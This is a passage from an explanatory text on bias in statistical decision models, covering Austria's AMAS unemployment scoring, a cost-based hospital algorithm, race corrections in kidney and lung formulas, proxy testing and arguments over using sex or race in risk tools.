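On the first day of unemployment, far more people were near the upper threshold than the lower one. Holl and colleagues report that, among people with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women would have been in the high group, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low group. The other 58% of men and 74% of women would have been in the middle group, with full support. These figures reflect the −0.14 and every other difference between the men and women in the data, such as age and occupation. The balance may have been worse for women later in a spell of unemployment, when the low group was much larger, but the published figures separate men from women only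 at the start.

### Which mistake hurt whom

In AMAS, a positive prediction meant that someone would soon find work, and it led to less support. A false positive was therefore a person who needed help and got less of it. A false negative was a person who would have found work anyway but took up a place on a programme, which cost the AMS money but did the job-seeker little harm apart from the time she lost. But if the system underestimated someone and wrongly placed her in the low group, she lost support too.

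Holl and colleagues give a "hit rate", the share of predictions that turned out to be right. At the start of a case, it was 80% for the high group and 85% for the low group. Even at these rates, many people would have been misclassified. The high group contained 32% of 440,000 cases, or about 141,000. If 20% of those predictions were wrong, people in about 28,000 cases would have received less support and then failed to find 90 days of work. The low group, with about 17,600 cases, would have included some 2,600 people who went on to work for at least 180 days.

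The hit rate in the high group was 80% for both men and women. The hit rate measures how often a high score was right, but not how many of the people who needed help did not get it, and Allhutter and colleagues criticise the documentation for reporting only hit rates. An agency can keep the hit rate steady while changing how many people it places in the group, which changes the number and kind of mistakes it makes.

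The AMS considered which errors were worse. It told the equal treatment ombud that it had set the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in the middle group, where job-seekers still received support. That aim is sensible, but it does not fit well with the original documentation, which described choosing a cut-off that gives equal weight to correct predictions of success and failure.

### "Harsh reality"

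The AMS defended using sex, age and health by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It argued that employers treat people differently on these grounds, so a model that ignored this would give unrealistic predictions. Its president defended the care variable in the same way, saying that the data showed care duties hardly affected men's prospects.

Allhutter and colleagues reply that the model helps make its own predictions come true. If the AMS spends less on people it expects to stay unemployed, fewer of them will find work, and when it updates the model with the new data, their predicted chances will fall further. Austria's Ombudsman Board made the related point that if predictions for the low group were usually correct, the AMS's help had done little to improve those people's prospects.

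They also dispute that the data show reality accurately. The law allowed the AMS to collect information about how employers recruit, but the model used almost only job-seekers' characteristics, so employers' reluctance to hire women appeared as a property of women. The categories were also crude. Some industries prefer women, yet the equation subtracted 0.14 for every woman, whatever her industry, and it split all occupations into "production" and "services".

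The defence and the reply are partly about different things. The AMS defended the accuracy of its predictions, and including a real difference is reasonable if the aim is to find out who needs help. The objection is much stronger against a rule that gives people less help because their chances are poor. For women near the upper threshold, the "harsh reality" coefficient had an effect that a supporter of women's employment might want. The feedback loop is still a prediction, because Allhutter and colleagues worked from documents and AMAS never got beyond its pilot. They also acknowledge that advisers could depart from the score, and that a policy of equal funding for men and women, which had recently ended, might have offset some of the damage.

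### An audit of the model for young adults

Achterhold and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical test of AMAS for fairness. They used a survey of people aged 18 to 28 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, together with official employment records for the same people. They kept the 678 who were under 25, used 70% of them to train their own models, and held out the other 30%, about 200 people, for testing. They then rebuilt the AMS's model for young adults from published coefficients. The AMS did not apply the low-chance rule to this age group, so the model only separated the high group from the middle group.

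In the test group, 67% of the predictions were correct. Only about a third of these young people found 90 days of work within seven months, so a rule that predicted failure for everybody, and gave them all full support, would have been right almost as often. Of the people AMAS placed in the high group, only half found work, compared with 73% in the AMS's own documentation. The model correctly predicted success for only 15% of those who found work, so it would have saved the agency very little money.

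The coefficient for women in this model was positive. Women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be placed in the high group, while the real difference in the share who found work was only nine points. Women's true and false positive rates were both 19 points higher than men's. Women who found work were therefore more likely than men who found work to get a correct prediction, but a larger share of women than men among those who didn't find work would have missed support.

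This is the reverse of the national figures for people with complete records, in which men were more often in the high group. An auditor who tested only one population would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The young women's advantage did not extend to mothers, because the care variable's negative coefficient more than cancelled the positive one. A young mother's predicted chance was well below that of a comparable man.

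Anyone repeating the calculation needs to know which logarithm the paper's coefficients use. Achterhold and colleagues say that they took base-10 logarithms of odds ratios from a 2020 Austrian report. The 2018 equation uses natural logarithms, because its examples convert 0.10 to 52%, whereas base 10 would give 56%. The coefficient for women, +0.20, is positive in either case, but in base 10 it means that their odds of finding work were about 1.6 times those of comparable men, and as a natural logarithm it would mean 1.2 times. The difference can move a person across the threshold, since a total of 0.40 is a 72% chance in base 10 and a 60% chance with natural logarithms. Base-10 coefficients have to be multiplied by 2.303 before they go into the usual formula, and the audit's results would change if that step had been left out.

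The gap is also based on very few people. The published rates imply that AMAS placed about 21% of women and fewer than 2% of men in the high group. If 40% of the test group were women, as in the data that Achterhold and colleagues used for one of their repairs, the high group contained roughly 17 women and two men. Nine or ten people were false positives, nearly all of them women. One more or one fewer false positive among the women would change their rate by about two points. The direction of the gap is credible because the positive coefficient has an effect in the same direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

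The audit has other limits. Achterhold and colleagues had to guess how the AMS defined care duties, so they used the number of a woman's children. For health, they relied on survey answers. In 2014 advisers were already deciding who got support, so some participants may have found work because of help that AMAS would have withheld. The AMS had also promised full support to everyone under 25, so the audit measured the harm that would have occurred if the agency had applied its general rule to them.

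### What the repairs changed

Achterhold and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps. They could adjust the rebuilt model's decisions afterwards, separately for women and men, but could not retrain it. They therefore also fitted a new logistic regression to their own data and tried several fixes on it. In the table, precision is the share of people in the high group who found work. The last two columns give the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

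| Model | Accuracy | Precision | False positive rate | Gap in selection rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AMAS, rebuilt | 67% | 50% | 7% | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, decisions adjusted by sex | 64% | 38% | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| New regression | 69% | 55% | 13% | 30 | 23 |
| New regression, training data reweighted | 66% | 48% | 11% | 10 | 9 |
| New regression, sex obscured in the data | 64% | 43% | 19% | 9 | 6 |
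| New regression, fairness constraint in training | 66% | 49% | 13% | 12 | 0 |
| New regression, decisions adjusted by sex | 65% | 45% | 17% | 3 | 3 |

A new model trained on local data was slightly more accurate, but its results were considerably less equal across groups. Every fairness correction then narrowed the gaps, and Achterhold and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance was tolerable.

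That conclusion overstates how well the repair of AMAS itself worked. Adjusting its decisions almost closed the gap between women and men, but raised the overall false positive rate from 7% to 11%. The published rates imply that the women's rate fell from about 19% to 14%, while the men's rose from almost nothing to about 10%. Some women would have gained support, but more men would have lost it, so more people who needed help would have gone without it. Of the people in the high group, 62% would have failed to find work.

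Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, did better on this count. It cut the gap in false positive rates from 23 points to nine and lowered the overall rate from 13% to 11%. But the model recognised only 22% of the people who found work, down from 31%, so the AMS would have spent more on people who did not need help. An employment agency can absorb the cost of a mistake more easily than a job-seeker can. With so few people in the test, small differences between the repairs may be due to chance.

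### What would happen without the system

Without AMAS, advisers would have judged each person's prospects themselves, and their judgement is not a neutral baseline. Allhutter and colleagues report a claim, made in AMAS's defence, that advisers' ratings of job-seekers' prospects were more pessimistic than the software's. They suggest the advisers may have been cautious, which would make sense if denying help to someone who needs it is the worse mistake. A proper comparison would check both sets of ratings against what later happened to the same people and count the mistakes in each. The audit could not do this, because it tested only the models.

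The agency could also have kept the prediction and changed the rule. The employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, simulated both approaches on Swiss data. They point out that nobody had shown that a person's risk of unemployment reliably indicates how much a programme would help her.

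Their data covered people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. In the test half, with 32,148 people, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. Zezulka and Genin estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk, and then filled the available places in order of priority. The Flemish version started with the highest risk. The Austrian one started with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, a stand-in for the AMS's middle group. These are the results when each person got the most effective programme that still had room:

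| Rule | Places | Long-term unemployment | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flemish | As in 2003 | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| Austrian | As in 2003 | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Flemish | Five times as many | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Austrian | Five times as many | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

The Austrian rule had no advantage in efficiency, although efficiency was the main argument for it. The Flemish rule left a gap only 0.2 or 0.3 points smaller, and Zezulka and Genin did not account for the uncertainty in their estimates of the programmes' effects, so it is safer to say that the two rules did equally well.

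The choice of programme and the number of places made more difference than who got priority. Giving people the programme that suited them best, instead of a random one, reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many. Vocational and computer training each lowered the risk by about 11 points on average, while job search programmes, which were much more common, raised it.

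The simulation also shows why anyone who corrects a score should check how the correction changes the decisions. Women had higher risk scores than men, so under the Flemish rule they received more of the places in good programmes. When Zezulka and Genin required the scores to meet a formal standard of equal treatment, women received fewer of those places, and the gap in long-term unemployment was 4.1 points instead of 3.2, making it larger than before the simulated policy began.

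The simulation's results depend on the assumptions that the Swiss records contain everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and people's later employment, and that programmes would work as well with five times as many participants. The simulation also uses data from only one country, from 2003. It is strong evidence against simply assuming that the Austrian rule is efficient, but it does not measure what AMAS would have done in Austria.

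### The court case and the end of the project

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. The ban took effect in January 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce the system nationwide. The authority argued that the AMS lacked a legal basis for this kind of profiling and that advisers might follow the computer without using their own judgement. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but a higher court overturned its decision in 2023. By then the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in a person's later decision.

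On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's finding that advisers had kept full authority over the decision, so AMAS did not break the European ban on certain fully automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the court was persuaded because advisers had to interview each job-seeker first, the software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting its results. An AMS guide for advisers, *AMAS ganz kurz KundInnenkommunikation*, also told them to distinguish the chances "calculated by the computer" from those set by the adviser.

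These safeguards were formally in place, but it is less clear whether they would have worked under pressure. AMAS was meant to save time, and correcting it and explaining the correction to the job-seeker would take extra time. Allhutter and colleagues cite a similar Polish system whose recommendations caseworkers hardly ever changed. The court saw no sign that Austrian advisers would do the same. Its ruling settled who was legally making the decision, not whether the predictions were accurate or the allocation was fair.

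The AMS won in court too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the agency deleted everything connected with AMAS and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Outside researchers can now test the system only with the published documents and coefficients. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive AMAS because too much time had passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regressions.

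## Finding demographic assumptions in the target, the inputs and the formulas

The AMS published its penalty for women, so critics could find it by reading a table of coefficients. Other demographic assumptions are harder to find. An institution can build one into its choice of what to predict, a laboratory can apply one before a doctor sees the result, and a postcode can carry one into a model that has no demographic inputs at all. An inspection that looks for all of them has five steps:

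1. Write down what the institution wants to know about each person.
2. Compare this goal with the model's target.
3. List every demographic input and every correction factor that depends on a person's group.
4. Test whether the other inputs predict group membership, and what this does to the scores.
5. Check whether the model fits each group.

The target comes before the inputs because most tests of a model compare its predictions with the target. If the target is a poor measure of the goal, a model can pass those tests and still do harm.

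### Comparing the target with the goal

Institutions usually care about things that nobody records directly, such as health or ability, so they train models to predict a recorded substitute. Fairlearn uses the social-science term "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures what it stands for. An inspector can check whether the target agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing, and whether it also measures anything else. For instance, a supervisor's rating reflects both an employee's work and the supervisor's prejudices.

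In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit should identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. They also want the audit to name each proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal. Their main example is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it.

### When cost stands in for illness

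American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products. They had data from a large academic hospital that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

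The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. Its target was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and race was not an input. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider their patients above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The laboratory results are a useful second measure because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. In those results, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with equal scores.

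The cause was the target, which was the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poor patients may still lack transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

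Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if she had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

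The 46.5% comes from the swap, which used patients' actual conditions, something a model can only predict. No retrained model produced it, although Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in their targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

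| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which is why the goal needs to be written down first. The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they save it mainly by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable cost instead.

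Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

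### Why tests against cost would miss the fault

The algorithm's scores were well calibrated for cost, its target. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only calibration would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

Error rates miss the same problem. Suppose a model predicts high costs perfectly, and only seriously ill people have high costs. The figures below are invented.

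| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seriously ill people | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, people with high costs | 80 | 50 |
| People the model flags | 80 | 50 |
| True positive rate, measured against cost | 80/80 = 100% | 50/50 = 100% |
| True positive rate, measured against illness | 80/100 = 80% | 50/100 = 50% |

The model makes no errors in either group when judged against cost, but it misses 20 people in group A and 50 in group B when judged against illness. An auditor needs a measure of the goal that is independent of the target to find these errors, such as the hospital's blood tests. An institution without such a measure could collect one for a random sample of people.

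### The race multiplier in the kidney formula

Some formulas contain demographic assumptions in the form of correction factors, which change a result according to the person's group. Until recently, American laboratories commonly used one to estimate a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, so the standard 2009 equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

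The American kidney institute NIDDK still publishes the equation for reference, in *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. For a woman with creatinine above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 × 1.159 (if Black)

Suppose two 55-year-old women both have a creatinine level of 2.8, which is four times 0.7.

- White woman: 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 × 1.018 = 18.3
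- Black woman: 18.3 × 1.159 = 21.2

An estimate of 20 or below, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size, is a key threshold for joining the American waiting list for a kidney transplant. With identical blood results, the white woman meets it and the Black woman doesn't. At their age, a white woman reaches the threshold at a creatinine level of about 2.6 and a Black woman at about 2.9. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the formula left out race.

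The multiplier could also help Black patients. Some treatments are unsafe for people with poor kidney function, so a higher estimate can keep a treatment available. This is one reason clinicians objected to simply deleting the multiplier. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) warn in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* that lower estimates could lead doctors to overdiagnose kidney disease in Black patients and withhold useful treatments.

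Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier and left the rest of the formula unchanged. Inker and colleagues compared this approach with new equations they fitted without race. They tested both on 4,050 people with directly measured kidney function, 579 of them Black. The table gives each estimate's median error, using their results and those in NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
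|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race, second blood marker added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Deleting the multiplier replaced an overestimate for Black participants with an underestimate nearly twice as large. Refitting the creatinine equation halved that underestimate, but it also made the estimates for everyone else too high, so the gap between the groups stayed the same. Adding a second marker, cystatin C, reduced the gap to about its 2009 size without using race.

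The 2021 creatinine equation looks better when measured by the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. That share was 87.2% for Black participants and 86.5% for others, compared with 85.1% and 89.5% under the 2009 equation. Large errors became about equally common in both groups, even though the difference between the groups' typical errors grew.

The 2021 creatinine equation in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* gives both women in the example an estimate of 19.3. NIDDK accepts the equation for routine use but recommends adding cystatin C when a result is near a threshold for an important decision. Removing race from a formula can make a real inequality harder to see. NIDDK warns that the creatinine equation appears to understate the true difference between Black and white Americans in the risk of kidney failure or death.

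The old formula's effects continued after laboratories stopped using it, because Black patients had already lost time on the waiting list. According to SRTR (2024), the American transplant registry, the national transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022 and began restoring lost time in January 2023. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had received a correction by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings before levelling off.

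Restoring the time depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one transplant centre where 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

### Who gains and loses from a single lung standard

A lung test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 international standard also adjusted the expected amount for race, setting it lower for Black and Asian patients than for white and Hispanic patients. In 2022 its developers introduced a race-neutral standard, which is in effect a weighted average across the groups.

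Suppose a Black veteran blows out 2.7 litres in one second, and the expected amount is 3.6 litres under the old standard and 3.9 under the new one. (The three volumes are invented, but the cut-offs are real.) His result falls from 75% of the expected amount to 69%. If the rest of his test is normal, this raises his military disability rating from 10% to 30%, which means a larger payment, but it also puts him below the 70% he needs to work as a firefighter.

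Applying both standards to the same national survey gives a rough estimate of the effects across the United States.

| Change under the race-neutral standard | Black people | White people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Findings of lung impairment without blocked airways | +141% | −69% |
| Adults whose results would bar them from firefighting | +754,000 | −1,270,000 |
| Military disability payments per year | +$1.1 billion | −$0.5 billion |

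Most of the adults in the second row will never apply to be firefighters, so the figure overstates the number of jobs at stake. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has also questioned the estimates, and that about 565,000 people, mostly Asian or outside the standard racial categories, would no longer count as having obstructive lung disease. An inspector who compared only Black and white patients would miss these people.

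Both standards are about equally good at ranking people by their risk of symptoms, hospital admission and death, so predictive accuracy doesn't settle which is better. They differ in where each group falls relative to the cut-off. Under the new standard, doctors detect more of the Black patients who are or will become ill, but also wrongly classify more healthy Black people as impaired. The reverse is true for white and Hispanic patients.

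Clinicians' concerns about simply removing race from lung-function formulas are clearest in surgery. Surgeons who used race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. Some patients might lose the chance of a cure, while others might avoid an operation their lungs could not withstand.

The main argument against the old standard is that some of the people it treated as healthy may not have been. Researchers set the expected values by testing people with no known lung disease. If more of the Black participants had undetected lung damage, perhaps from polluted air, the adjustment would have made that damage look normal. Nobody yet knows how many of the new findings are false alarms and how many are disease that the old standard missed. An inspector checking any correction factor should therefore ask who was in the reference group and how the researchers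 decided they were healthy.

These disputes matter more when there are cut-offs, because a small change in the expected value can then affect someone's job or income. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, reports that physicians and researchers argued against the use of race in lung testing and persuaded the American Medical Association to change its guide to rating impairments. They also warned against relying too heavily on supposedly objective cut-offs.

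### Testing for proxies

Even if a dataset omits race, its other columns may contain much of the same information. The hospital algorithm's inputs excluded race but included detailed records of patients' costs. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model with many such inputs can pick up a racial pattern.

To test for this, an auditor can train a second model to predict group membership from the first model's inputs, then evaluate it on people who were not in its training data. Accuracy alone is misleading when a group is small. About 12% of the records in the hospital study belonged to Black patients, so a model that always predicted "white" would be right 88% of the time.

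A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen group member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test should use all the inputs together, because combinations can predict group membership better than any single input, as they did in the DUO data. The test also requires knowing each person's group, which many institutions don't record.

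A high AUC shows that the inputs contain information about the group, but not that the model uses it or that anyone is worse off. For example, when the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm changed the target, it kept the same inputs. This test would therefore have given the same result before and after the change, even though the change removed 84% of the measured bias.

The next step is to check whether an input still predicts the outcome among members of the same group. For example, an invented car insurer sets prices by area and does not know its customers' ethnicity. It has 1,000 customers in group A, of whom 800 live in area X, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 800 live in area Y. The table shows two possible patterns in the share of customers who make a claim each year.

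| | Pattern 1: area X | Pattern 1: area Y | Pattern 2: area X | Pattern 2: area Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Group B | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All customers | 5% | 10% | 6% | 9% |

The area predicts a customer's group equally well in both patterns. In the first pattern, it also predicts claims within each group, perhaps because area Y has more dangerous roads. Customers in group B pay more on average, but a customer from group A who lives in area Y pays the same as her neighbours. The correlation between area and ethnicity does not by itself show that these prices are unfair, although people may still object to charging drivers for where they live.

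In the second pattern, the area makes no difference within either group. It seems to predict claims only because it stands in for ethnicity. A driver from group A in area Y pays for a 9% risk when hers is 5%, while a driver from group B in area X pays for a 6% risk when hers is 10%. The insurer should look for the real cause of the difference, such as annual mileage, and use that instead.

An input can pass this check and still do harm if the target is wrong. A patient's past costs may predict her future costs well within every racial group, but they will still understate the illness of people who have trouble getting care.

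### Checking how a pooled model fits each group

The last step is to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each group, using people whose data were not used to build the model. The 2009 kidney equation, for example, had no average error for either group in the data its developers used to fit it, but it overestimated Black participants' kidney function in the later test. Inker and colleagues found that differences in how the studies measured kidney function could explain that overestimate, but not the gap between the groups.

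The comparison should cover several ranges of scores, because errors can cancel out. Suppose half of a group has a predicted risk of 10% and an actual risk of 5%, while the other half has a predicted risk of 30% and an actual risk of 35%. The average predicted and actual risks are both 20%, but the model overstates the risk for one half and understates it for the other. An auditor can also fit a separate model for the group and check whether it predicts better than the pooled model for new people in that group. If it does, the pooled model was probably missing a relationship specific to the group. If it doesn't, the group may just be too small to support its own model.

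When a pooled model fits one group badly, collecting more data from that group doesn't always solve the problem. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data used to develop the creatinine equations, and Inker and colleagues tested the effect of varying that share from 0 to 100%. Changing the share moved the error from one group to the other, but the gap between them stayed the same. No mix of participants allowed a single formula based on creatinine, age and sex to fit both groups. Adding cystatin C reduced the gap because it provided information about each person's kidneys that creatinine did not.

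The racial mix of the people used to develop an equation still affects its accuracy. Equations that other researchers had developed in mainly white populations were less accurate for Black participants. Inker and colleagues had too few participants from other racial and ethnic groups to check how accurate their own equations were for those groups.

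## Deciding whether the model should use a demographic attribute

Deleting a demographic input can replace one error with a larger one, as the kidney formulas showed, so an institution that finds such an input still has to decide whether to keep it. An attribute-aware model uses a person's sex, race or age, either as an input or by applying a different formula to each group. An attribute-blind model gives the same score to any two people whose other inputs match. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this requirement anti-classification. A model can meet it and still use other inputs that act as proxies for sex or race.

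### What a blind model gets wrong

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide who needs the most intensive services under supervision. It scores people on their criminal history and other risk factors but leaves out sex. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp compared the scores of 14,310 people with their later arrests. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, a summary of their 2016 study, reports that men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested again, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Among people with scores from 10 to 12, which count as moderate risk, the chance of a new arrest was 52% for men and 37% for women.

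Suppose that 80 men and 20 women have such scores. A blind model must give them all the same estimate, and the most accurate one is their average, 49%. That is three points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. As with other pooled formulas, the smaller group gets the larger error. If a probation office supervises everyone with an estimate above 45% more strictly, it will include all 20 women, although their real average is 37%.

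Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that scores like this can lead to unnecessarily harsh decisions about women, and they report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men. The PCRA may not need separate tools, because it ranks women by risk about as well as it ranks men. Women's risk is lower than men's at the same score, so officers could keep the instrument and read its scores differently for each sex. Separate formulas are more useful when an input predicts the outcome differently in each group.

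The case for using one attribute doesn't justify using another. In a separate study of 34,794 Black and white offenders, those with the same PCRA score had roughly the same chance of arrest regardless of race, so adding race would have done little to improve predictions. Including an attribute also doesn't help much if the formula gives it the wrong weight. The PCRA includes age, yet Palo Alto University's *PCRA Overestimates Recidivism Older Offenders Underestimates Younger Offenders* reports that it overestimates the risk of older people and underestimates that of younger ones.

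All these results use arrests as the outcome, and an arrest depends on the police as well as the person. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Black and white Americans who commit the same minor offence often face arrest at different rates. The same score can therefore correspond to the same chance of arrest in both groups and still overstate how often Black people offend. The figures for women have the same weakness if police arrest women less readily, although this is less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one for violent crime.

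Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper with the same title, extend the argument beyond criminal justice. They prove that when a college values both well-prepared students and a diverse class, several popular fairness rules almost always leave it with less of both than it could have had. The rules they criticise include limits on the direct or indirect influence of race and requirements of equal error rates. They would rather an institution state its goals openly and choose the policy that comes closest to achieving them.

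Corbett-Davies and colleagues' argument is easiest to accept where people's interests agree. They contrast admissions with diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everyone and all patients want an accurate estimate. In admissions, accepting one applicant means rejecting another, and people can reasonably disagree about what the college should value, which better predictions will not settle.

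### Objections to using the attribute

A man with a PCRA score of 11 could complain that an attribute-aware model raises his estimated risk from 49% to 52% because of what other men have done. He might say he should be treated as an individual.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen replied to this kind of complaint in 2011 that evidence that looks individual also relies on generalisations, a point Aigner and Cain had made about test scores. If using facts about other people were enough to violate the man's claim, every prediction would violate it, including a blind one. Treating people as individuals more plausibly means taking the available relevant information into account, and a model can fail to do that without using any protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its predictions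 may be right on average for each neighbourhood, but it turns away creditworthy people it could easily have identified.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gives the complaint a narrower basis, which this reply does less to weaken. On his account, treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, by giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their own lives and by not treating their future choices as if their group had already made them. Unlike sex, a criminal record partly reflects a person's choices. This account explains why the man's complaint seems stronger than that of a patient whose doctor uses his sex to estimate his risk of a disease, since getting the disease is not a choice he will make.

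Even so, Eidelson's account doesn't clearly favour the blind model. In that model, men's arrests raise the women's scores, so the women are also judged by other people's choices. And a model can give weight to a person's own choices while using her sex, as long as sex doesn't displace the other factors. Skeem and her colleagues cite a compromise by Frase and others in which women could receive lighter sanctions that reflect their lower risk, provided that men's sanctions stay proportionate to their current offence and previous convictions. The man might still resent the difference, but his punishment would not exceed what his own conduct deserved.

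Another objection is that people may feel insulted to learn that a government formula adds risk points for their group, even if the score is right. The former students in the DUO case felt insulted. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, a Black student from Wisconsin, describes her shock that an algorithm "using race to predict our future was even a thing."

The best answer to the objection that using a demographic attribute stigmatizes people is that leaving it out can harm them more. If a score that ignores sex puts a woman under needlessly strict supervision, that harms her more than an insult would. But this answer only works if using the attribute improves something for the people it marks, so an institution that cannot show any improvement has no justification for the stigma.

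*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises the more basic objection that sex and race are not separate causes that a model could isolate. It discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men. Women had applied more often than men to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one path from sex directly to admission and another through the choice of department. An analyst can then hold the department fixed and measure the "direct effect" of sex.

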